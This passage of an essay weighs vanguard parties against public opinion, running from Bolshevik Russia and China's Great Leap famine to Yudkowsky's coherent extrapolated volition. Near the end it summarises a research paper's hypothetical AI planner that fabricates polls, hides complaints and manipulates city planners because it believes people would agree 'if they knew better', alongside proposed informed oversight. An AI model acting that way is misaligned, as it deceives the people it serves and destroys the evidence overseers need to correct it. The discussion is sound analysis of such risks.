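In *The Russian Revolution*, Luxemburg agreed with much of what Lenin and his colleague Leon Trotsky said about the election, including that the Assembly was out of date and that the Bolsheviks should not have entrusted the revolution to it. But she thought it followed "automatically" that they should annul the result and hold new elections without delay. She mistakenly believed that people had voted before the Bolsheviks took power, which made the Assembly seem more outdated than it was. The mistake doesn't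 affect her inference. If an election is unreliable because voters lacked information, they should vote again once they have it.

Trotsky had argued against this conclusion, saying that people learn so quickly in a revolution that the cumbersome machinery of elections cannot keep up, especially in a huge country with poor communications. Luxemburg replied that representatives can change their positions after an election because people can keep putting pressure on them. England's Long Parliament, for example, began by deferring to the king and ended by abolishing the monarchy. She concluded that getting rid of democracy did more harm than the problems it was meant to solve, because it took away people's means of correcting the faults of their institutions.

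Trotsky was right that news travelled slowly and opinions changed fast, so the party's knowledge of what distant peasants wanted would have been as outdated as the election results, and the party had less reason to correct it. A second election would have been difficult in the winter of 1918, with fighting in the south, though Russia had managed the first one during a world war.

It is disputed whether the manuscript was Luxemburg's final verdict. The 2017 Neodemocracy blog post *Rosa Luxemburg’s Attitude towards the Russian Revolution after the November Revolution* points out that she later opposed calling an election for a similar assembly in Germany. Even if she did change her mind, that would not by itself refute her earlier argument.

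### The soviet elections of 1918

After closing the Assembly, the Bolsheviks could still say they answered to workers and peasants through the soviets. Many towns elected new soviets in the spring of 1918. Rosenberg (1985), in *Russian Labor and Bolshevik Power after October*, reports research by Roy Medvedev and Vladimir Brovkin showing that the Mensheviks and SRs made large gains, including popular majorities in every provincial capital that voted.

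Some historians conclude from this that workers had turned against the Bolsheviks politically, but Rosenberg thinks that economic collapse mattered at least as much. He studied the Conference of Factory Representatives, an independent workers' assembly in Petrograd that the Mensheviks helped organise. Average unemployment was 50.5% at the factories that sent delegates and for which he had figures, compared with 21.6% at other large factories. Metalworkers, many of whom had lost their jobs when weapons orders stopped, were involved in more than three quarters of the protests he catalogued.

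Rosenberg's evidence suggests that these workers had no lasting loyalty to the opposition, which had no convincing plan for feeding them either. But those who voted against the government because they had lost their jobs still voted against it. Workers also protested about more than food and wages. About forty of the incidents Rosenberg records were responses to shootings, arrests or other repression, and seven large meetings in May demanded the return of the Constituent Assembly.

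On 14 June, the Bolshevik-controlled central executive of the soviets expelled the Mensheviks and right-wing SRs and told local soviets to do the same. The Conference then called a general strike in Petrograd for 2 July. According to reports at the time, as many as 100,000 of the city's 146,000 workers supported its goals. The government criminalised any sign of sympathy for the strike, arrested organisers and placed machine guns at railway junctions, and the strike failed. Later that month, after Left SRs assassinated the German ambassador and attempted a revolt, the Bolsheviks excluded much of that party too.

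According to official figures given by Anweiler, Communists (as the Bolsheviks now called themselves) made up 52.4% of delegates to provincial soviet congresses in the first half of 1918 and 90.3% in the second. The increase is very weak evidence of what voters wanted, since they could no longer choose most of the alternatives. In September, the Vyatka soviet ruled that only Communists and a small allied group could belong to it. Factories and army units without a party branch could propose candidates, but the party had to approve them.

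The Bolsheviks used similar reasoning in the army. In 1917, they had supported soldiers who wanted to elect their officers. In 1918, they abolished these elections, explaining that soldiers had needed them only when officers served the landlords. They said that workers now had their own government, trusted it, and had therefore given it the right to appoint commanders. If the party already embodied the workers' will, it could assume their trust and did not need to ask what they wanted.

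### Petrograd and Kronstadt, 1921

By the end of the civil war, according to Anweiler, Bolshevik leaders freely admitted that most Russian workers opposed them, but doubted whether these were still the same workers as in 1917. Cliff reports in *Trotsky* that the number of industrial workers fell from about 3 million in 1917 to 1.2 million in 1921–22. Many had joined the army, taken government jobs or returned to their home villages. Lenin said that the working class had ceased to exist as a class, though its party could still rule on its behalf. Aleksandr Shliapnikov, a former metalworker who led a dissenting group called the Workers' Opposition, congratulated his party on being "the vanguard of a non-existing class".

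Lenin had a point that the workforce had changed. But if the new workers were too different from the old ones to speak for the working class, it is hard to see how a party run largely by officials could speak for it.

In February 1921, workers in Petrograd went on strike after the government cut their food rations and closed factories. They first demanded food and freer trade, and soon also free speech, the release of socialist prisoners, and free elections to their soviets and unions. The government declared martial law and ended the strikes with threats and material concessions.

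Sailors at the nearby naval base of Kronstadt, who had been among the Bolsheviks' most loyal supporters in 1917, sent a delegation to find out what was happening. On 1 March, a meeting of more than 10,000 sailors, soldiers and workers unanimously adopted a list of demands. They wanted:

- new elections to the soviets after a period of free campaigning
- freedom of speech and the press for workers, peasants, anarchists and left-wing socialist parties
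- the release of socialist prisoners and of workers, peasants, soldiers and sailors arrested for political activity
- equal rations for all workers
- the right of peasants to control their land and keep livestock, provided they hired no labour

These demands were consistent with the principles the Bolsheviks had set out in 1917. The rebels did not want the Constituent Assembly back, and they asked for no political freedom for landlords or capitalists. They turned down supplies from the SR leader who had presided over the Assembly. Lenin had argued that the soviets were a higher form of democracy than a parliament, which made it difficult to object to electing them freely.

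The government called the revolt a White conspiracy, and Trotsky, the commissar of war, demanded unconditional surrender. Almost a third of the Communists in Kronstadt left the party. After a failed attack on 7 March, government troops crossed the frozen gulf and took the base on the 17th and 18th. They shot hundreds of rebels on the spot and imprisoned hundreds more.

At the party's Tenth Congress, held during the revolt, Trotsky attacked the Workers' Opposition, which wanted trade unions to manage the economy and had not joined the revolt. He accused it of making a fetish of democracy and placing the workers' right to elect representatives above the party. He said the party's "revolutionary historical birthright" entitled it to maintain its dictatorship even if it "temporarily clashed with the passing moods of the workers' democracy".

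In 1917, Lenin had still offered reasons why that particular election misrepresented the people, whereas Trotsky's principle applied even if the voting had no faults. Trotsky called the workers' opposition a passing mood but gave no test to distinguish a mood from a considered judgement. Workers could have shown that their views were lasting by expressing them in repeated free elections, but the party would not allow these.

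The congress also applied the principle to the party itself. A resolution drafted by Lenin dissolved all groups with their own platforms, on pain of expulsion. Yet the congress gave way to the peasants on economic policy, replacing the seizure of grain with a tax and allowing them to sell their surplus. As with the land decree, the party conceded something people wanted but kept the power to decide who should govern. In David Enoch's terms, such concessions could improve people's lives without restoring their sovereignty.

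### What Bakunin and Trotsky had predicted

The revolutionary Mikhail Bakunin had foreseen much of this in *Statism and Anarchy* (1873), where he predicted that a Marxist government would be rule by a privileged minority. When Marxists replied that the minority would consist of workers, Bakunin answered that they would be former workers, who would look down on ordinary workers from the heights of the state and represent only themselves. Marx objected in his private notes on the book that workers in government would still be workers, just as a factory owner is still a capitalist after he joins a town council.

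Marx's comparison is weak because a factory owner who takes office still has his factory. A metalworker who becomes a full-time official gives up his old job and depends on the government for his new one. According to figures Cliff cites, 11% of party members worked in factories in 1919, while 53% were government officials.

In *Our Political Tasks* (1904), an attack on Lenin's plans for the party, Trotsky warned that the party organisation would replace the party, the central committee would replace the organisation, and finally a dictator would replace the central committee. By 1919 the middle of this sequence was well under way. Between March and December, the Central Committee met six times, while two smaller bodies it had set up met 29 and 110 times. In 1922, Lenin admitted that the party's policy depended on the prestige of a small "old guard", and that a slight conflict within this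 group could destroy its power to decide policy.

Bakunin blamed the corrupting effect of office, whereas Trotsky blamed a way of organising in which leaders think for everyone below them. Office can't be the whole explanation, because Germany's Social Democrats, who were also Marxists, led a government after the war and left it after losing votes in the 1920 election. They had not claimed that the workers' true interests entitled them to stay. Trotsky's account fits the contrast between the two parties better, yet he defended the party's birthright in Russia in 1921.

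### How much the civil war explains

Many of the Bolsheviks' defenders blame the civil war. Cliff, a British Trotskyist, compares the government to the captain of a raft in a storm, who cannot allow what the captain of an ocean liner can. He quotes the historian E. H. Carr, who wrote that the Bolsheviks would not tolerate organised opposition but that "no opposition was prepared to remain within legal limits". Right-wing SRs did set up a rival government on the Volga, SRs from several factions killed Bolshevik officials, and the White armies came close to winning. The party's 1919 programme described its limits on political rights as temporary.

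The war surely made the repression much harsher, and it ruined the economy that any elected government would have had to run. It does less to explain the decision to overrule people. Lenin could already point to an armed revolt by Cossacks on the Don in December 1917, but full-scale civil war began only in the late spring of 1918, after the dissolution had closed off one peaceful way to replace the government.

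Carr's claim about the opposition is also too sweeping. In May 1918, the Mensheviks condemned foreign intervention and refused to take up arms against the government, but the Bolsheviks still expelled them from the soviets the next month. The Bolsheviks readmitted them in November, then harassed them for the rest of the war. Civil war also doesn't always make elections impossible. The United States held a presidential election during its civil war, in 1864, although Abraham Lincoln had expected to lose. It had much older institutions than Russia and an enemy that mostly held separate territory, so the comparison shows only that a government fighting a civil war can hold an election it might lose.

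The period after the fighting stopped is the best test of the explanation. In February 1921, the soviets' central executive announced that peace made it possible to hold new elections and revive the soviets. Within weeks, strikers in Petrograd and sailors at Kronstadt were asking for those elections to be free. The Bolsheviks refused, and after the revolt they eliminated what was left of the other parties by arresting their members, forcing them to recant or letting them emigrate. In 1923, Trotsky wrote that the Communists were the only party in the country and that during the dictatorship "it could not be otherwise".

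## Famine, revolt and the judgement people gave afterwards

In 1919, Lenin predicted that most working people would learn from experience that his party represented their real interests. By 1923, they had no legal way to vote against it, so its claim depended on how well they lived under its rule and whether they would eventually agree that it had been right. These two measures can conflict, since people may do well under a government they hate or remember fondly one that ruined them.

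### Collectivisation

The Bolsheviks had given the peasants land in 1917, and in late 1929 Stalin began taking it back. Officials pressed peasants to give their fields and animals to collective farms, from which the state could more easily take grain to feed the cities and pay for imported machinery. The party said that peasants would be better off on large farms with tractors. It blamed resistance on kulaks, supposedly rich peasants who exploited and misled their neighbours, though officials could use the word for almost anyone who objected. In 1930 and 1931, the government deported about 1.8 million people as kulaks.

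For a few months in 1930, the peasants had something close to a vote on collective farming. By early March, well over half of them belonged to collective farms, at least on paper, and there were riots across the countryside. Stalin then published an article blaming local officials for using force, which peasants took as permission to leave. By the summer, fewer than a quarter of households were still members. The party resumed its collectivisation campaign that autumn, and by 1937 nearly all peasants belonged.

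When harvests fell in 1931 and 1932, the Soviet state went on taking grain, and in early 1933 it stopped hungry peasants from leaving Ukraine and the Kuban to look for food. The historians R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft estimated that up to 6.5 million people died across the Soviet Union (cited in Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015, *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*). Some demographers have since estimated nearly 9 million deaths. Historians still disagree about whether Stalin meant to destroy Ukrainians as a nation.

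Defenders of collectivisation argue that it funded the factories that later helped defeat Nazi Germany. Economists dispute how much it contributed. Even if it was essential, this would show only that some people's deaths served the interests of others, not that the party did what the peasants who died would have wanted if they had been better informed.

### The Great Leap Forward

According to Meng and colleagues, Mao warned party members in 1957 not to repeat "Stalin's mistake" of taking too much grain, which he thought had turned Soviet peasants against their government. A year later he launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to overtake Britain's industrial output within about fifteen years. The party merged farms into huge communes, where peasants ate in communal kitchens and could not legally store their own grain. It also sent millions of peasants to build dams or make steel in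 small furnaces, and in some places crops rotted in the fields.

The famine that followed, from 1959 to 1961, killed more people than any other in history. *Great Leap into Famine* (Ó Gráda, 2011) reports specialist demographers' estimates of 18 million to 32.5 million deaths. *How much schizophrenia do famines cause?*, a 2023 paper on the effects of hunger before birth, gives about 30 million as the most commonly cited figure. The historian Frank Dikötter estimated 45 million or more. Ó Gráda objects that Dikötter reached this total by adding half to an existing estimate and by assuming an implausibly low normal death rate, which makes more of the deaths look abnormal. James C. Scott, in the London Review of Books' *Tombstone*, calls Dikötter's figure 10 million higher than most experts' estimates but "not preposterous". A few scholars in China have proposed totals below 5 million, which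 most specialists reject.

Bad weather contributed to the famine, though researchers disagree about how much. China was one of the poorest countries in the world and had suffered many famines before 1949, so it had little margin for error. But the government chose to take workers off the land and grain out of the villages. In Anhui, the worst-hit province, the urban death rate rose 3.6-fold and the rural rate almost eightfold.

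### What Beijing could not find out

Officials risked punishment for reporting poor harvests and could expect promotion for reporting miraculous ones, so they had reason to hide the hunger that the mass line was supposed to bring to the leaders' attention. Leaders in Beijing believed that the state's granaries would hold 50 billion *jin* of grain (25 million tonnes) in 1960, but they held about a quarter of that.

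Local officials exaggerated harvests during the Leap, but before it they had often under-reported them so that their villages could keep more grain. The government had campaigned against this, so when villagers said in 1959 that they had no grain, officials could assume they were hiding it and search their houses. A party that expects people to hide grain and to misunderstand their own interests can attribute any complaint of hunger to deceit or confusion.

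The party had also lost many people who could have checked the figures. Meng and colleagues note that a purge of supposed rightists in 1957 removed statisticians and demographers whom the government needed to forecast production. Journalists were afraid to report what they saw. Lu Baoguo, a reporter for the state news agency, saw corpse after corpse from a bus window in Henan in 1959 but wrote nothing, because he had seen what happened to people who told the truth.

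In July 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Leap in a private letter to Mao during a party meeting at the mountain resort of Lushan. Mao circulated the letter and attacked it. In his *Speech At The Lushan Conference* (1959), Mao complained of touchy comrades who "don't want to hear bad things, only good things", and advised them to listen. Peng soon lost his post. A participant who describes the meeting in Time's *No Dissent* had expected the Central Committee to correct the radical policies, but it did the opposite.

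It is hard to say how many lives Peng could have saved. Meng and colleagues call him the only top leader known to have raised the possibility of famine, and think the state could have taken less grain that autumn, before the deadliest months, if he had been heeded. Ó Gráda thinks Peng was protesting less about famine than about the follies of the Leap's first phase. After his dismissal, other officials knew what would happen if they spoke up. Some leaders said that reports of falling harvests, if true, showed that local officials were not enforcing the collective system strictly enough.

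Ó Gráda concludes that the leaders discovered the scale of the disaster late because they had created a closed system of government. Mao was visibly shaken by reports from Henan in October 1960. Liu Shaoqi, China's head of state, learned how bad things were when he visited his home village in 1961. Other historians think Mao knew much more, much earlier. If they are right, better information would not have been enough, and people would also have needed a way to make him act on it.

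At a conference of 7,000 officials in early 1962, Liu blamed the disaster mostly on human error. China Books Review (2026) quotes another leader, Peng Zhen, as saying that everyone "from Chairman Mao to the lowest branch secretary" bore some responsibility. Liu also admitted that much of Peng Dehuai's letter had been accurate, but upheld the verdict against him. Both Liu and Peng Dehuai later died after persecution in the Cultural Revolution. The public learned even less than the officials had, and according to The China Story's *The Mass Line on a Massive Famine* (2014), the first clear indication of the famine's scale came in 1981, when the demographer Ansley Coale analysed newly released statistics.

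### Why productive regions starved

Meng and colleagues found that China's villages kept enough grain in 1959 to prevent mass starvation, after the state had taken its share. They estimated that people needed an average of 804 calories a day to stay alive, and that the villages had about 2,329 per person. Mass starvation was therefore possible only if the food was very unevenly distributed.

Across 19 Chinese provinces, researchers found higher famine death rates where food production per person was higher, the opposite of what we would expect in most famines. Because officials had falsified harvest reports, the researchers estimated production from weather, land and population. They also checked the pattern in 511 counties, using the 1990 census to see how many people born around the famine years had survived. Counties naturally suited to growing grain had fewer survivors born in those years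 than their conditions would otherwise predict.

They explain this by the way the state collected grain. It set each region's quota in advance, using harvest figures that were often two or more years old, and took a larger share from productive regions. It did not adjust the quota when a harvest failed. They illustrate the effect with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of food:

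| | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 240 | 163 | 0 |
| State takes or supplies | takes 106 | takes 29 | supplies 134 |
| Actual harvest in a bad year | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Food left to eat | 94 | 107 | 134 |

There is enough food for everyone, but people starve in Region A, which grew the most. A government that changed its quotas after seeing the harvest could have fed all three regions.

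Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32–43% of the famine deaths. Differences in how zealously provinces carried out the Leap explained very little of the variation. Ó Gráda had found that the famine was worst in China's poorest regions and where harvests fell furthest. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a region can grow a lot of grain and still be poor, and both studies link deaths to unexpected shortfalls.

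Inflexible quotas are not unique to vanguards. China had bad roads and few telephones, so any government that tried to plan its whole food supply would have struggled. The researchers add that fixed quotas helped the central government, because local officials had less reason to lie about a harvest if its size did not affect what they owed. But a government needs fixed quotas more when it has made honest reporting dangerous. Hungry people who can publish, protest or vote can alert the government before the next statistics are ready.

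Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, studied officials' ambitions by comparing provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with those led by alternates. Alternates could gain a great deal of status by becoming full members, who had little chance of rising further. Kung and Chen reported that alternates took about 3% more excess grain and that political rank explained 16.83% of the excess death rate.

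This finding is not safe to rely on, though if correct it would be striking evidence that officials starved the people they governed to please their superiors. The editors of the American Political Science Review wrote in an *Expression of Concern* (2023) that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable. In *The Emperor Strikes Back*, Kung (2014) again found an effect of rank by comparing officials just above and below the line between full and alternate membership. That design is better, but Kung also co-wrote the original article, and other researchers have challenged the theory. Meng and colleagues used Kung and Chen's data on purges as one of several measures of political zeal, though their main result does not depend on that measure.

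### Literacy, life expectancy and the right comparison

Defenders of communist rule point to real achievements. About 28% of people aged 9 to 49 could read in the Russian Empire in 1897, compared with about 87% in the Soviet Union in 1939. Chinese life expectancy rose from around 40 in 1949 to about 65 in 1980, despite the famine. Monthly Review's *Did Mao Really Kill Millions in the Great Leap Forward?*, a partisan defence that also disputes the death toll, compares China's life expectancy in the 1970s favourably with that of other poor regions.

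In 1989 the economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen credited India's opposition parties and free press with preventing a famine on China's scale since independence. But they also calculated that, because India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's, India had more extra deaths every eight years than China had in the whole famine.

Before crediting these gains to vanguard rule, we would need to know how the same people would have fared with similar schools and clinics under a government they could remove. The Indian state of Kerala gives some idea. Its voters elected a communist government in 1957, and communists have since won and lost power there many times. By about 1990, people in Kerala lived at least as long as people in China. Kerala had a head start in education, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it shows that a poor population can make such gains while keeping the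 right to dismiss its rulers.

It also matters which policies produced the gains. Most peasants would accept a vaccine or a village school without being overruled. By the time of the Leap, according to Ó Gráda, China had virtually eliminated smallpox, plague and cholera. The party relied on its claim to know better mainly for policies that people resisted, the largest of which was collectivisation. One exception was China's 1950 marriage law, which banned child marriage and forced marriage against the wishes of many villagers and surely benefited many women. But unlike the communes, which took choices away, the law gave those women a choice that their families had denied them.

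### What people did when they could answer

In May 1953, the East German government raised workers' production quotas by 10% without raising their pay. Building workers in East Berlin went on strike on 16 June. The government withdrew the increase that day, but on 17 June about a million people in some 700 places struck or demonstrated, and many demanded free elections. Soviet tanks crushed the rising, and at least 55 people died. The party called it a fascist coup attempt organised from the West. In a poem he wrote that summer, the playwright Bertolt Brecht, who supported the socialist state, asked whether the government might find it easier to dissolve the people and elect another.

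Polish workers organised for longer. After strikes in August 1980, the government agreed to allow independent trade unions, and within about a year Solidarity had nearly 10 million members in a country of 36 million. Perhaps a million of them also belonged to the Communist Party. It would be hard to find clearer evidence of what workers wanted, short of an election. On 13 December 1981, General Wojciech Jaruzelski imposed martial law and interned thousands of activists, and police shot dead nine striking miners at the Wujek colliery. Jaruzelski later defended martial law mainly as a way to prevent a Soviet invasion, an argument about the lesser evil, not about what workers really wanted.

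In 1989, Poland's Communist party negotiated a partly free election that it expected to survive. It reserved 65% of the seats in the lower house for itself and its allies. Solidarity won all 161 lower-house seats it was allowed to contest and 99 of the 100 seats in the new Senate. Turnout in the first round, on 4 June, was only about 62%. Many Poles therefore expressed no preference, but very few of those who voted chose the party when they had an alternative.

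East Germans voted freely on 18 March 1990, with a turnout of 93%. The conservative alliance that promised rapid unification with West Germany won 48%, and the renamed former ruling party won 16%. Alliance 90, which included many of the dissidents who had led the protests the previous autumn, won 2.9%. Many of these dissidents had hoped for a reformed East Germany, so they could be right about the old government without knowing what people wanted instead.

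Voters returned former communists to power in Poland in 1993 and in Hungary in 1994, so the earlier votes were not simply votes against socialism. Both parties had accepted that they could lose elections, and both left office when they lost.

### Nostalgia

In a 2019 Pew Research Center report, thirty years after communist rule ended, 85% of people in Poland and in the former East Germany approved of the change to a multiparty system, but only 54% did in Bulgaria, 51% in Ukraine and 43% in Russia. In a 2021 survey by the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, 49% of Russians preferred the Soviet political system and 16% preferred Western-style democracy. In 2025, the Romanian firm INSCOP found that about 56% of Romanians considered the communist regime a good thing for their country.

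A defender of vanguard rule could reasonably say that this is the later agreement Lenin predicted. It took a long time, but many people who have lived under both systems now prefer the earlier one. We can't dismiss them as victims of propaganda while accepting the Poles' answers at face value. Many Russians lost their savings, jobs and sense of security in the 1990s and have good reason to value what they had before.

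But they may not be judging how the party overruled people. A woman can miss her job at the state factory, and the nursery next to it, without thinking that tanks should have stopped her parents from voting. In a 2009 poll, 57% of eastern Germans said East Germany had more good sides than bad, or mostly good ones. Ten years later, the great majority there told Pew they approved of the change to multiparty democracy.

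Russians were also overruled when the Soviet Union ended. In March 1991, about three quarters of those who took part in a Soviet referendum voted to keep a reformed union, though six of the fifteen republics boycotted the vote. In December, the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared the union dissolved. About 92% of Ukrainian voters had just backed independence, but Russians had no such vote. Some of their regret at the union's end may be resentment at another decision made without their consent.

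When pollsters do ask about the sacrifices, the answers change over time. In 2019, 46% of Russians told Levada that the results of Stalin's rule justified the people's sacrifices, up from about a quarter in 2012. Very few of them had been adults under Stalin, so the rise probably reflects Russian politics and television in the 2010s more than the events of the 1930s.

Some of the people who suffered most also speak well of those who ruled them. The historian Zhou Xun interviewed nearly a hundred survivors of China's famine. Ó Gráda reports in *Leaping into Darkness* (Dublin Review of Books, 2014) that Zhou found Mao revered almost everywhere she went. In one devastated county in Henan, almost every home had his portrait. The survivors mostly blamed local officials, whom they had seen stealing food and beating people.

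The survivors may have been right to blame local officials, but the government had encouraged them to do so. Meng and colleagues describe how, after the famine, it ran campaigns blaming bad weather and corrupt bureaucrats, and allowed peasants to punish local leaders. The survivors' praise of Mao is therefore weaker evidence, as any approval is when a government has helped to produce it. Interviews with survivors also cannot include the views of the people who starved to death.

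### When opinion followed

Leaders in democracies sometimes overrule public opinion too, and people later agree with them. In June 1967, the United States Supreme Court struck down the laws against interracial marriage that remained in 16 states. In a Gallup poll the following year, 20% of Americans approved of such marriages and 73% disapproved. Approval first exceeded disapproval in 1991, and it reached 94% in 2021.

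One can approve of the judges for acting before the public agreed and still condemn a vanguard for doing so, because the ruling let more people make decisions about their own lives. It forced no one to marry, and it stopped majorities from punishing couples who wanted to. Opponents could still argue against it and try to amend the Constitution. When Alabama voted in 2000 on removing the unenforceable ban from its state constitution, about 40% voted to keep it, and they weren't punished for doing so.

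The Court was also not as far ahead of public opinion as the polls suggest. Fourteen states had repealed their bans in the previous fifteen years, and approval had risen from 4% in 1958. Opinion might well have kept changing without the ruling, though couples in the 16 states that still had bans would have had to wait.

Stockholm's congestion charge is a more ordinary example. Most residents opposed it before the city began a seven-month trial in January 2006. Traffic fell noticeably, and that September a narrow majority voted to keep the charge. Five years later, about two thirds supported it. Like Lenin, the politicians had predicted that people would change their minds once they had experienced the policy, but they let residents test that prediction through a trial and a vote.

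| | Great Leap Forward | 1967 marriage ruling | Stockholm charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it imposed on opponents | Loss of their farms, kitchens and freedom to move | An end to their power to ban other people's marriages | A fee of up to 60 kronor a day |
| Whether they could argue against it | Only at great risk | Yes | Yes |
| How they could reverse it | They could not | By amending the Constitution | By voting after the trial |

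A policy that is small and easy to reverse needs much less certainty about what people will think later. If Stockholm's politicians had been wrong, drivers would have lost some money for a few months. Open argument also makes later agreement more informative, because the people who came to approve had heard the opposing case. The marriage ruling was hard to reverse, so the case for it depends more on the people it freed than on a prediction about opinion.

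### Choosing the cases

Either side of this argument can support its case by choosing the right examples. People who want judges to lead opinion mention interracial marriage more often than the death penalty. In June 1972, the Supreme Court struck down death penalty laws as states then applied them. Support for executions in Gallup's polls rose from 50% that March to 57% in November and 66% in 1976. Thirty-five states passed new death penalty laws, and in 1976 the Court allowed executions to resume. We remember leaders as far-sighted when opinion later follows them and often forget the others, so a list of famous reforms will exaggerate how often the public comes to agree.

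The cases cited against vanguard parties are selective too. The Soviet Union and China had the worst famines, and most communist governments never caused anything comparable. Governments with other doctrines have also presided over terrible famines, as Britain did in Ireland in the 1840s and Bengal in 1943. But most people who have ever lived under a vanguard party lived in the Soviet Union or China, so these are not marginal examples.

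A fair sample would also include vanguards that gave up power. Nicaragua's Sandinistas, who called themselves the vanguard of the people, took power in a 1979 revolution and ran a literacy campaign that won a UNESCO prize. In February 1990, they held an election that most observers expected them to win. They lost by 41% to 55% and handed over the government. Their leader, Daniel Ortega, won back the presidency in the 2006 election. He has since jailed his rivals and made it impossible for himself to be voted out.

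## Minds that think much faster than the people they speak for

Every vanguard described so far consisted of ordinary people, who had about as much time to think as those they overruled. A *fast mind* is any enhanced human or artificial system that does much more thinking per calendar day than an ordinary person. One that thinks 1,000 times as fast as we do could do about 38 years of thinking during a two-week public debate, and about 115 years during a six-week election campaign.

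Suppose the strikers at the engine factory have two weeks to answer the employer's offer of a 10% raise, and most of them want to accept. A fast mind has given their situation the equivalent of decades of human thought. On the last morning, it tells them that they have misjudged their interests and should hold out for a share in running the factory.

The strikers may well be wrong, since two weeks is not long to think about rents, pensions and the firm's order book. The fast mind can explain their mistake by their lack of time, which is less insulting than a charge of false consciousness and often true. But hurried people make all sorts of mistakes, so if nearly all the strikers have erred in the same direction, the fast mind still needs to find a common cause, such as ideology.

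The party had trouble explaining how it had escaped the influences that misled everyone else. A fast mind has more time to think, but it may still be misled by the same ideology. If its developers trained it on the books and newspapers of the strikers' society, it learned from much the same sources as the strikers did. In thirty-eight years of reasoning, it might find the errors in those sources or build an elaborate theory on them.

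The fast mind then has to work out what the strikers would want if they had thought for as long as it has. Finally, it has to show that it may act on that answer against their vote. Speed doesn't help with this, because Estlund's objection that knowledge doesn't make anyone a boss applies however the expert acquired it.

### What we would want if we thought faster

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to define what it would mean for a machine far more intelligent than people to do what they want. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would not really help him. Yudkowsky says Fred's *volition* is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

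Yudkowsky defines humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as what we would wish for if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. To illustrate thinking faster, he imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would find a simpler way after another week's thought. His example of being more the person you wish you were is Fred, who has decided to kill Steve out of hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by his decision once the hatred had faded.

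Yudkowsky uses *distance* to describe how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. At a short distance, the person would agree as soon as he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. At a long distance, he would find the conclusion incomprehensible.

The machine would act only where people's extrapolated wishes converged. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%. Yudkowsky also proposed that preventing something should require less agreement than bringing something about, though he was already reconsidering that rule when he published it. Where people's wishes diverged, the machine would leave the matter open. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, uses pizza as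 an example. If nearly everyone would want to stay alive but people would still disagree about toppings, the machine should protect their lives without interfering in their choice of toppings.

Yudkowsky described several safeguards:

- If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the machine does not guess. It waits, calls a programmer or shuts down.
- The programmers may switch the machine off before its final launch, but they may not steer it towards answers they like.
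- A "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.
- If the machine finds that people would not want such a machine, it replaces itself with something they would want, or shuts down.

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) resembles Lukács's imputed consciousness, since both attribute to people thoughts they have never had, which someone works out without a vote. But Yudkowsky starts from each person's actual mind, so a striker's church, savings and fear of bloodshed, which Lukács left out, would count. His procedure also allows the answer that humanity doesn't want anything coherent, while Lukács's did not allow a similar answer.

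Yudkowsky also rejected rule by the wise. When a reader suggested that a few people might have better goals than humanity as a whole, he replied that programmers who wrote their own standard of wisdom into the machine would be taking over the world by proxy. He argued that if the best people are not good enough, the machine should extrapolate everyone's wishes.

Yudkowsky was just as strict about people who claim to know each other's volition. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that "settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. But Yudkowsky thought different precautions applied to machines. He suggested that silence might be an appropriate reply to people who disagreed with the CEV, because arguing could discourage them from working out their own philosophies. He also expected the system to give way to direct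 voting once people were "grown enough to handle it". This is uncomfortably close to an educational dictatorship, though he denied that a CEV would have any moral authority and hoped it would provide only emergency first aid.

The earlier doubts about idealisation apply here too, since different procedures could extrapolate the same person to different wishes. A mistake in the procedure might also be hard to notice. Arbital had suggested combining people's wishes through a bargaining method from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a lottery gives everyone an equal chance of becoming dictator if bargaining fails. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a disastrous flaw. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to torment everyone else, and the torment would be 100 times as bad as a wonderful future would be good. The lottery's 1% chance of torment would then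 outweigh its 99% chance of a wonderful future, so the other 99% of people would concede almost anything to avoid it. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who might miss this, perhaps including himself, is not reliable enough to implement CEV. Arbital advises against attempting it with a project's first advanced AI.

### The planner that forged the polls

A machine could also act on its own opinion of what people would want, without Yudkowsky's safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that is helping to plan a new city. The system decides that one layout is optimal for every neighbourhood, persuades the city planners to adopt it, fabricates polls showing popular support and hides records of complaints. It knows that most people would dislike the plan, but believes that they would agree "if they knew better".

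The researchers, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, call this scenario paternalism. They suggest that training might have occasionally rewarded the system for changing people's minds, or that the system might have learned to distrust human oversight. In their scenario, the system also knows that people would object if they had all the relevant information. This seems to contradict its belief that they would agree if they knew better, unless "knowing better" means something other than being informed, such as sharing the system's taste in cities. A party can make the same shift, from what workers would want if they had the facts to what they would want if they agreed with the party.

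If the system expected informed people to like its plan, it could inform them and ask. By forging the polls, it destroys the evidence that might show the planners it is wrong, much as false harvest reports kept the leaders in Beijing from seeing their mistakes.

Shah and colleagues propose *informed oversight*, in which the overseers know everything the system knew when it produced a plan, and judge the plan correctly. The overseers might start by asking for the plan's main side effects. The researchers don't know whether this will work in practice. They expect supervision to become harder as systems become more capable than their overseers, especially when the systems work at machine speed, and plan to use other AI systems to help.

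### What thinking faster leaves out

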